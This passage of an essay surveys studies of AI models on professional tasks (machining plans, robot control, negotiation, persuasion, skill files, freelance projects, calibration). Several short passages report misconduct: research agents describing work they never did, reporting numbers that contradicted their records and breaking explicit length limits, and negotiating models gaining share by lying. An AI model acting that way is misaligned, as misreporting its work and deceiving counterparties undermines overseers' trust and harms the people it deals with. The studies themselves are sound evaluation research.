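Some other mistakes need a different explanation. Gemini's plans often involved clamping one end of the part, machining some features, and then turning the clamp 90 degrees to drill a hole in the end it still covered. Someone who had never seen a lathe could spot this problem in a sketch. Karvonen attributes the models' poor physical reasoning to a lack of data, since machinists rarely document the details of a job. That explanation fits the advice on chatter much better than the blocked hole, which looks like a failure of spatial reasoning.

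The test used one part and one judge, with no marking scheme. When the same machinist repeated it on newer models, up to Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, the models recognised more of the part's features but showed little or no progress in reasoning about clamps and tools.

A second engineer, Andy, gave models from early 2026 the engineering drawings of two parts and asked them to plan how to make each on a lathe, in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. A program checked each plan against 30 to 50 requirements, such as doing the rough cuts before the fine ones. Models sometimes produced a fully correct plan for the simpler part but never for the harder one.

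Every model rejected a bar of metal that was long enough for the part but left too little to hold, and the models usually put the operations in the right order. But they omitted steps that they had included correctly in other attempts, such as supporting the free end. Asking them to review their own plans did not improve the scores, even with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes.

This inconsistency matters because one mistake can spoil all the later steps. If a model meets each of 40 requirements 95% of the time, independently, only about 13% of its plans will be error-free. Such a model has the knowledge, but a workshop would need a machinist to check its plans before using them.

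Software can do some of the checking. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system in which an openly available model makes the planning decisions and geometric algorithms execute and verify them. On the accompanying benchmark of 4,294 parts, which scores the machine instructions in simulation, the system beat programs written by agents using leading commercial models, although its own model had no training on machining plans. This suggests that a planner can avoid many spatial errors without learning more about the trade. But geometry alone does not determine whether a thin brass rod will chatter, so this kind of checking does less to replace the machinist's advice about chatter.

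These results may already understate what the best models can do, because neither of the two engineers' tests included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes a jump in Astra's spatial reasoning, and OpenAI showed three-dimensional models that Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car transmission. Rerunning both tests would show whether better spatial reasoning also removes the practical mistakes or only exposes them more clearly, as better vision did for Gemini.

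### Steering a robot

Until recently, language models were poor at moving robots. In Anthropic's own tests, models improved most reliably when they could give high-level commands. They seldom completed a whole task when they controlled an arm or hand directly.

By November 2026 language models were doing considerably better. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten household and industrial tasks, then ten scored attempts per task in new rooms with different lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

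Between practice and scoring, a model kept only the notes and code it had written. It therefore had to put whatever it learned from practice into explicit form. A person who practises pouring from a kettle also improves in ways they cannot describe, and these models had no equivalent way of retaining them. (Robots that developers train on demonstrations do, because the training changes their weights.)

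GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, all tasks with rigid objects and an easily specified target. No model reliably loaded a dishwasher, and only five dishes ended up in the rack across 90 attempts. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Success at 61 of these attempts is strong evidence that training mainly on text does not rule out physical competence, but weak evidence about craft skill, because tasks like loading a dishwasher don't require an apprenticeship and the whole test took place in simulation.

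Results on a real robot were lower, but they are rising quickly. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a two-armed robot. It succeeded in 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, each tried 30 times, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was also the first model to tie a knot or spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

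新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in autumn 2026 in which a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once someone told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. The model could evidently make the movement, and one sentence supplied the relational tacit knowledge it lacked.

All four leading models in that contest did worse than a specialised robot controller at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. But *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published in late November by Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, puts language models first and second in its combined ranking, ahead of every dedicated controller. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

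Researchers have also begun to connect models to laboratory equipment, which means the models no longer depend on a beginner to carry out their advice. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for a laboratory robot and its instruments, while researchers designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each run had met its criteria.

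## Testing negotiation

An inspector can check a machined part against its drawing, but a price alone doesn't show whether anyone negotiated well. That depends on the worst price each side would have accepted, which both usually keep secret.

### What the record leaves out

When a union and an employer settle a pay dispute, outsiders usually learn the opening demand and the final figure but little of what was said in between. Much of a negotiator's skill is in those discussions, in working out the other side's reservation price (the worst price they would still accept) and judging when to concede or leave.

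Textbooks cover preparation well. They teach students to work out their best alternative to a deal before the talks start, to refuse anything worse, and to trade concessions on issues that matter more to one side than to the other. They also give rules of thumb, such as making each concession smaller than the last. But a student can't learn from these rules whether a particular buyer is about to give way.

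Transcripts add the order and wording of concessions, so a model can learn some of the timing from them. But a transcript of a real deal seldom shows how much further either side would have gone, so readers, and usually the negotiators themselves, can't tell a good guess about a reservation price from a bad one. Classroom exercises are more informative because the instructor gives each side its private limits in advance. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) collected more than 25,000 transcripts of models bargaining under such rules in *PieArena*.

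A negotiator should leave when the best available offer is worse than the alternative. That rule is easy to write down, but judging whether the current offer is the best available depends on reading the other side.

### Scoring a deal by its outcome

Suppose a seller will accept as little as 60 and a buyer will pay up to 100. Any price in between leaves both better off, and they have 40 to divide, which researchers call the pie. At a price of 85, the seller gets 25 of the 40, or 62.5%. If the seller had another offer of 80, the pie would be only 20, and the same price would give the seller 5 of it, or 25%.

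The share of the pie can mislead unless the test also reports the agreement rate. A seller who takes 62.5% but closes only 70% of the possible deals earns 17.5 per negotiation on average, while one who settles for half and closes 95% earns 19. The test should also count deals that are worse than no deal, such as a sale at 55 in this example. An agent that accepts everything has a perfect agreement rate, so some cases should have no price that suits both sides.

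When a negotiation covers several issues, the parties can also increase the total value they share. If a job candidate gains 8 from a later start and the employer loses 2, agreeing to it adds 6 to the total, however they divide it. Researchers therefore compare the total the parties achieved with the largest one possible.

Timing is harder to score. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, compares models' play with an equilibrium, the play that game theory predicts from fully rational parties. The equilibrium specifies when the parties should settle as well as on what terms. The study covers 2,160 negotiations by nine models, whose prompts contained all the rules of the game but not the equilibrium strategy.

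### Early results

Early models were easy to exploit. In *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023), people haggled with a model over the price of a car. Some got it to agree to any price they liked, while others failed to get even an average price. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which models bargain with one another. GPT-4 was the best of four models, and a model could win substantially more often by pretending to be desperate or acting aggressively.

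*LLM Rationalis?* examines the timing of concessions more directly. It compares people with four models by fitting a curve to each side's successive offers to measure how suddenly and rigidly they moved. People adapted to the situation and inferred the other side's position. The models started from the extremes of the possible range and aimed for the same points whether or not they had the stronger bargaining position. One would expect this of a negotiator who knew the textbook tactic of opening high but had never learned to read an opponent.

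But *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a study that found the opposite bargaining style. In bargaining games with several players, the models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people made bolder offers that others rejected more often. Both groups gained a similar total surplus. The two studies used different models and games, so models may not have a single bargaining style.

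### Agents bargaining for people

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition to find out which instructions work for AI negotiating agents (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts, and every agent bargained with every other. The exercises were the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer, and the agents completed about 120,000 negotiations. The published version of the paper covers more than 180,000, according to MIT Sloan.

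Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, and so earned more points overall in the lease and job exercises. When they reached a deal, they claimed less of the value than colder agents, while dominant agents claimed more. This is consistent with the trade-off between share and agreement rate in the example above, which negotiation teachers have long described in people, although the prompts differed in many ways besides warmth. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so the competition compared prompts and didn't measure how well models negotiate.

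When one model is stronger, it gets the better deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in simulated retail haggling. In one case, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to $900, which was $400 over budget.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real goods for 69 employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in the market whose deals Anthropic honoured. Anthropic also ran parallel markets that randomly assigned each participant an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sold for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought for $2.45 less.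 The median price was $12.

The people with the weaker agent didn't notice, and rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Of 28 people who had Haiku in one market and Opus in another, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to Opus about one time in six. Client satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of a negotiating agent. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by the sellers who gave them. This differs from the MIT result for dominant agents, but the MIT competition had far more negotiations, which made an effect easier to detect.

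In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its client's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked relational tacit knowledge of their own clients, rather than of the people they traded with. In Project Deal, one agent bought its client a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

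### A shop that gave away its stock

Those agents mostly faced other agents, but in Anthropic's *Project Vend* a model dealt with people trying to take advantage of it. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and answering customers on the office messaging system. Staff talked it into giving them numerous discount codes and some free goods, including a tungsten cube. The model also quoted prices for metal cubes without researching them and sold them below cost. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind.

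The model also failed to learn from these mistakes. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models, displayed what the shop had paid for each item, and made the model check costs and delivery times before quoting. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it refused. Anthropic concluded that the checking procedures had helped and that the chief executive probably hadn't.

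Adversarial customers could still mislead the shop's two agents. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made them behave like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the shop's mistakes are weak evidence about missing expertise, since the warning against selling below cost is in business textbooks.

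### People against models in 2026

Zhu and colleagues found GPT-5 to be a much tougher bargainer when they tested it against students finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. In the first exercise, each student sold a property to the model, negotiating only the price over up to six rounds of messages. Across 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the pie on average. In the earlier example, with a seller at 60 and a buyer at 100, that is a price of about 76, compared with 80 for an even split. The model did significantly better than the students whether or not it had extra software that tracked the other side's apparent preferences and planned each round.

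However, the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought, and no pairs of students did this exercise, so some of the gap may come from the roles. The study also used one price-only exercise at one business school, though Zhu and colleagues cite research finding that trained students do about as well as professional negotiators.

The second exercise was a negotiation over a job offer with several issues, and the students had just been coached in trading one issue against another. They took 53.8% of the pie and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that was not significant over 40 sessions.

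Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value two negotiators of the same kind created together in a similar job exercise. Pairs of students created 87.4% of the maximum possible value. Pairs of GPT-5 agents created 96.0%, but pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 agents created 80.0% and pairs of Gemini 2.5 Flash agents 75.4%. With the extra software, no model did significantly worse than the students.

Most of the 13 models in the study almost never accepted a deal worse than no deal, and the worst did so about 5% of the time. But Zhu and colleagues had excluded models that couldn't reliably walk away from a case where no deal suited both sides, so these figures are poor evidence of how common that weakness is.

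These results conflict less with Project Vend than they seem to, because the classroom exercises gave a model its own limits and the value of every term in writing, while the model running the shop had to find out its costs itself. GPT-5's success shows that a model can bargain well over a price once someone has worked out those limits and values for it. GPT-5 did have to guess the students' limits, but a negotiator can get a good share by holding firm, even if its guesses aren't very accurate.

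A model may not need to guess each side's interests if both sides will confide in it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After each pair in one group had finished, a model interviewed the two sides separately and in confidence about their interests, then proposed a revised deal that took effect only if both accepted. Both accepted 87% of the time. The pairs had evidently missed deals that both sides preferred, and the model could find them because each side told it things they had kept from each other. Pairs in the control group had no chance to revise their deals, so it's unclear how much they would have improved them without the model.

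### Why persuasion looks easier

Models have done better still at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

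The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. Models also beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, by 5.9 points. In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for Save the Children asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. They raised donations by 6.6 pence on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by 21.3 pence.

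The models' lead seems to come mainly from supplying explicit knowledge faster than a person can type. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to the debaters' length and pace, the models had no lead over debaters who had trained against the model, though matching champions at their own speed is still impressive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Conversations in which the human persuader relied on stories, shared values or careful listening were no more effective than those that relied on facts, which suggests that a canvasser's feel for people makes little difference in a text chat.

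The effects also faded. Among people who answered again, typically ten months later, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

Persuasion may be easier to learn from text than bargaining because people publish arguments to convince strangers, and some readers in online discussions report changing their minds. Bargainers have good reason to keep their reasoning private. Feedback on persuasion also comes within minutes, as in these experiments. A persuader has no concessions to make, so the eagerness to please that cost the shop money did no harm here.

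The comparison is loose because the persuasion and bargaining studies used different models and opponents. GPT-5 also did beat trained students on price. Models' bargaining skill may catch up quickly, since a program can score a classroom exercise as soon as it ends, which lets developers use thousands of these exercises in post-training.

### What nobody has tested

These studies of humans bargaining against models cover single deals, whereas a buyer and a supplier may deal with each other for decades. Zhu and colleagues had models read the transcripts and judge what reputation each negotiator would earn. In contests between models, those with better reputations than their opponents took a smaller share, and those that lied more took a larger one. A typical difference in reputation or lying corresponded to about two percentage points of share. In a single exercise a lie has no later consequences,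 so a model that learned from such scores might learn to bluff in ways that would drive away a real firm's suppliers. Some of the restraint that experienced negotiators show is unwritten, and developers have begun to ask about it. In *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Loupia (2026) reports that Anthropic is consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

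The tests also omit silence as a tactic. In person, a negotiator can leave an offer unanswered until the other side improves it, but turn-based chat exercises leave little room for this. Hackenburg and colleagues' platform ended a conversation if either side was inactive for four minutes.

These experiments also did not put a model in a room or on a call with the other party. Hackenburg and colleagues note that rapport and a speaker's standing may matter more face to face, and that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested. They also cite studies in which political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than text, so the advantage of being present may be smaller than negotiators believe. However, those studies measured changes of opinion, and a negotiator in the room also watches for signs of the other side's limit.

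## Deciding whether missing knowledge caused a failure

Many professional failures look like missing expertise but have another cause. Anthropic's model, for example, ran a shop at a loss even though the lessons it needed were in business textbooks. A model may lack information about the particular client or building, or developers may have trained it little on the work because no program can check the result. The job may require sight or physical handling, or the user may have written a poor request, as some beginners in the laboratory trials seem to have done. A firm that pays its experts to write down their methods will gain little if the model failed because nobody told it the client's budget.

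### Supplying the knowledge and trying again

The most direct test is to give the model the knowledge it seems to lack, keep everything else the same, and see whether it stops failing. Karvonen's brass part, which Gemini planned to machine without allowing for chatter, would suit such a test, though nobody seems to have run it. It would go like this:

1. Run the task as it stands ten or twenty times and note how each attempt fails. A handful of runs is not enough. If a model succeeds half the time, two sets of ten identical runs will differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.
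2. Have a machinist write down the thick-bar method in general form, for any slender part in soft metal. The advice must not contain the plan for this part, or the test will only measure whether the model can copy.
3. Repeat the runs with the advice, using the same model, tools, request and marking. Check in the logs that the model opened it.
4. Repeat them with irrelevant text of the same length, since extra text can change a model's behaviour whatever it contains.
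5. Have the model write its own advice in a separate session, and run the task with that. If this works as well as the machinist's version, the model already had the knowledge and wasn't using it.

Gemini's plans also left a clamp covering the end of the part that needed drilling. If the advice stopped the chatter but the clamp still blocked the drilling, the shop would know that missing know-how had caused only the chatter.

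Giving the model the missing advice is a better way to confirm a knowledge gap than to rule one out. If the advice works, somebody was able to put the missing expertise into words, so it was what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge. If it doesn't work, the model may still lack something that no text conveys, or it may have the advice but be unable to apply it, like Ryle's poor chess player.

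Other suspected causes need a different change.

| Suspected cause | What to change | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Missing local facts | Add the background a new colleague would get, such as the client's history and house rules | Whoever adds the facts may slip in expertise too |
| A badly put question | Have a specialist write the request | A good question can contain half the answer |
| Missing senses | Add a photograph, a reading or a description from someone who was there | The person describing the scene has already done the noticing |
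| Careless work | Tell the model to inspect its output before handing it over | The model may not recognise the fault |
| Little training on such work | Only a developer can change this, by training the model on a version that a program can check | The training may also teach facts |

### SkillsBench

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) carried out much of this procedure on a large scale, using skill files (written procedures, sometimes with scripts, templates or reference documents). Agents attempted each task without skill files and again with files that people had written and vetted. In another condition, agents wrote their own files.

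The first version of the study, from February 2026, reported that curated files raised the pass rate by an average of 16.2 percentage points, with gains of 51.9 points in healthcare and 4.5 in software engineering. Files that the models wrote for themselves lowered the rate by 1.3 points, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of such files. One would expect these results if gaps in the training text were limiting the models. Programmers, unlike clinicians, publish most of what they do, so curated files would add less in software engineering, and models can't fill the gaps by writing down knowledge they never learned.

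The revised version supports that reading less well. It covers eight fields and 87 tasks, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours. A program marks each result pass or fail. Li and colleagues tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets the model use files and tools), with three attempts per task in each condition. Curated files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The fields no longer include healthcare, and the gain in software is now 11.6 points. The last column below shows each gain divided by the failure rate without files.

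| Field | Tasks | Pass rate without files | Pass rate with curated files | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 50% |
| Media and content | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 27% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 21% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 19% |
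| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 18% |
| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 18% |

Li and colleagues conjecture that the fields that gained most from files depend on specialised procedures that are scarce in pretraining data. They did not count how often each procedure appears in a corpus, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia. The explanation may hold for natural science, but it fits finance less well. Agents without files did far worse in finance than in software and mathematics, yet files removed about the same share of failures in all three.

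The fields also contain few tasks. On one task the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 94.4%, which alone would raise the average of a five-task field by more than 18 points.

A more serious objection is that the task selection favored skill files. Reviewers wanted tasks that were much easier with a file and rejected those that showed no measurable difference between the conditions, so the average gain is a poor guide to what a file would do for an ordinary job. The files were also unusually good, scoring 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, against 6.2 for public skill files in general. Li and colleagues call their set-up optimistic.

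They also left out the control with irrelevant text, and accept that some of the gain could come from longer input. Besides professional method, the most helpful files contained ready-made scripts, the quirks of particular data sources, and details of the file format that the marking program would accept, which are specific to that test. A cleaner experiment would supply the method, the scripts and the format separately.

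Agents did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when given curated files, compared with 16 of 84 in the first version. Even the largest drop, 7.4 points, could easily be due to chance, since it amounts to four fewer successes in 54 attempts per condition. But the logs show that a few files did cause harm, by leading agents to use a heavier method than the task needed or to replace an approach that had been working.

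Even with good files on tasks chosen to suit them, about three quarters of the failures remained. A better file might fix some of these, but others probably have nothing to do with written procedure.

### Files the model writes for itself

Testing a model with files it wrote itself ought to show whether it has the knowledge but fails to use it. According to *SkillGenBench* (2026), agents in the first version of this test wrote their files after seeing the task and used them at once. In the revised version, one session writes the files and a fresh session does the task with only those files. The three combinations tested this way scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files, while curated files raised the scores of the same three by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

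Li and colleagues read the logs and found three reasons for the drop. Sometimes the second session never found the files, sometimes writing them interfered with the work, and sometimes the files stated false information confidently. Only the third reason suggests that the models lacked knowledge of the procedures.

*FinSkillBench* (2026), a test of investment management tasks, makes the first explanation less likely in at least one field. Excluding one weak performer, the models loaded their own files in 97.7% of attempts, but accuracy rarely improved.

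*Skill∞* (October 2026) describes a method that starts with a generic skill file and improves it automatically. On SkillsBench, agents passed 60.7% of the time with the improved files, 56.4% with human-curated files, 45.5% with no files and 42.9% with files they had simply written themselves. So the agents lacked useful procedures at the start, but they didn't need an expert to supply them. Such a method needs a way to tell better files from worse ones. SkillsBench provides one because a program marks every task, but a hospital ward or law office usually can't.

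An agent can have the right file and not use it. Li and colleagues found that agents usually opened the files placed in front of them. But *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that scores on the same tasks dropped substantially when agents had to choose which files to load, and dropped again when the researchers mixed in distracting files from a collection of 34,000. A tester who doesn't check the logs could easily mistake a failure to load the right file for a failure of the advice in it.

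### Comparing professions

SkillsBench has too few tasks per field to compare professions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is broader, with 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI built it by asking professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to turn their own work into assignments, which typically take an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model of autumn 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

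That figure covers only part of each occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks involving "extensive tacit knowledge", manual work, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people. Each request also contained the full background, which an employee often has to find. A ranking of occupations on GDPval would compare the parts of each job that someone can write down completely. An accountant might rank above a nurse manager because more of the accountant's judgement fits into a request, and a reader could not tell this from the scores.

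GDPval reports two side experiments that come close to the procedure above. In one, removing the background from the requests lowered the scores, as missing local facts would. In the other, GPT-5 was given a general instruction, containing no occupational knowledge, to check its work and look at its documents as images before submitting them. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and graders' preference for the model's work rose by five percentage points. The failures this fixed came from a lack of checking, not a lack of expertise. For most models, the most common reason for losing to the human was failure to follow the instructions, which can also be explained without missing expertise.

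### A score that rose sixteenfold

Unwritten standards matter more in the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analyses. The median project took 11.5 hours. The researchers gave agents the original brief and files, and three people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least equal to the freelancer's. The researchers had first tried itemised marking schemes, but a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, so the judges had to recognise good work without a complete list of criteria.

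In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The limits of text explain little of the 2.5%. What animators and draughtsmen have written about their trades cannot have changed much in a year. Developers may have bought private examples or trained on more images and video, so knowledge could still have played a part, but the original failures suggest a more ordinary explanation. Mazeika and colleagues found that 35.7% of the agents' deliverables were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files. A typical fault was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Agents were also bad at checking and fixing their own work, especially in architecture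 and games.

Incomplete and broken files together affected at most 53% of the deliverables, and fixing those faults alone could in principle account for the whole rise. But evaluators also judged 45.6% of deliverables to be of poor quality, and a lack of trained judgment would show up in that category. Counting Fable 5.2's failures in the same categories would help show whether taste improved or only reliability.

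A diagnosis of missing expertise therefore applies only to the model tested. A firm that found a gap in 2025 would have to retest each new model before spending money to fill the gap. The rise is weaker evidence about work that requires people to deal with one another, because the index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Agents still failed on nearly 59% of the projects it includes.

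### The case that checkability matters more

Models could be good at programming because programmers write a great deal or because a program can check their code. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Their claim is about AI research. If the same were true of professions generally, models would do well where developers can give them unlimited practice that is graded automatically, and badly elsewhere, however much anyone has written.

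*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, and each paper's authors then graded its work as a conference submission. The agent did all the engineering without help, but its papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

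The first failure Kirgis and colleagues list is poor judgement of what counts as publishable. This fits both accounts, since researchers pick up that judgement from colleagues and no program can mark it. The other failures are harder to blame on unwritten expertise. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on, so the problems remained even after they had been pointed out in writing. The agents also used less than half their budget and broke explicit limits on length. This is early evidence from only two papers, graded by people who knew an AI had written them, but the drafts were bad enough that bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

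*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports a similar result from the physical sciences. Nine agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers on problems set by scientists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Knowing not to misreport work in these ways doesn't require tacit expertise.

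Two other results fit the checkability account poorly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. The agents had a measurable target, but their best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. A clear score was evidently not enough, though this was a single technique. The Remote Labor Index fits the account even less well. Mazeika and colleagues used human judges because no automated system could assess the projects, yet success on them rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The account could still explain this rise if agents carried over skills from checkable work such as coding, or if developers now use models to grade work during training. Both explanations are plausible, but they broaden the idea of checkability until it covers most of what models do well.

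Telling whether a model failed for lack of text or for lack of automatic marking requires tasks that have one but not the other. SkillsBench can't separate the two explanations, because a program marks every one of its tasks. Two results from earlier tests roughly meet this condition. GPT-5 bargained over price better than trained students, which favors the marking explanation because bargaining has little useful text but is easy to mark. Models also beat champion debaters at persuasion, which favors the text explanation because persuasion has plenty of text but no automatic marking. Neither result is conclusive, because a generally capable model might do well at both tasks for reasons unrelated to either explanation.

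A developer could get more convincing evidence by training three copies of a model. The first would train on newly collected text from a trade such as machining, including mentors' advice and annotated plans. The second would get no new text, only practice in a simulator that marks each plan, and the third would get both. Machinists would then judge the three copies and the original model on parts that none of the models had seen. If practice alone closed most of the gap, checkability would be the better explanation. If the text alone did, the original model had lacked knowledge. The simulator would have to model chatter for practice to teach the model to avoid it.

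Outsiders can run a cheaper version by giving skill files to agents on open-ended work and having professionals judge the results blind. Large gains from the files would favour the text account, and small gains the checkability account, provided the files were good. Outsiders can't directly measure the effect of automatically marked practice, because developers don't publish how much of it their models have had in each profession.

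## Checking a model's confidence and when to hand over to a person

Finding out why a model fails takes many runs, but a professional usually has a single answer and must decide whether to act on it or ask a specialist. Most models will give a percentage if the user asks how sure they are, but the figure is useful only if it tracks how often the model is right.

### How to measure confidence

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model claims 80% confidence on 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. Discrimination is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that a model is calibrated but does not discriminate if it states its overall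 accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, often ten of them, and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends on how the tester draws the bins, and it doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

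The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, so a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Scores also improve when the questions are easier, so a fair comparison between models uses the same cases.

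AUROC measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three meanings of a model's confidence: the probabilities it gives to its tokens, the confidence it states in words or numbers, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can conflict, and most users see only the last two.

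### What missing knowledge does to confidence

In the clinic whose notes never mention a bedside cue, the model's best prediction was a 14% risk of serious illness for every patient, while a doctor who could recognise the cue gave either 50% or 5%, depending on whether it was present. The table scores these forecasts and two others. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher forecast risk than a randomly chosen well one, with ties counting as half.

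| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with the cue, 5% without it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.088 |
| 50% if the notes mention the cue, 10% if not (doctors record it half the time) | 0 | 0.65 | 0.106 |
| 14% for everyone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.120 |
| 45% for everyone | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.216 |

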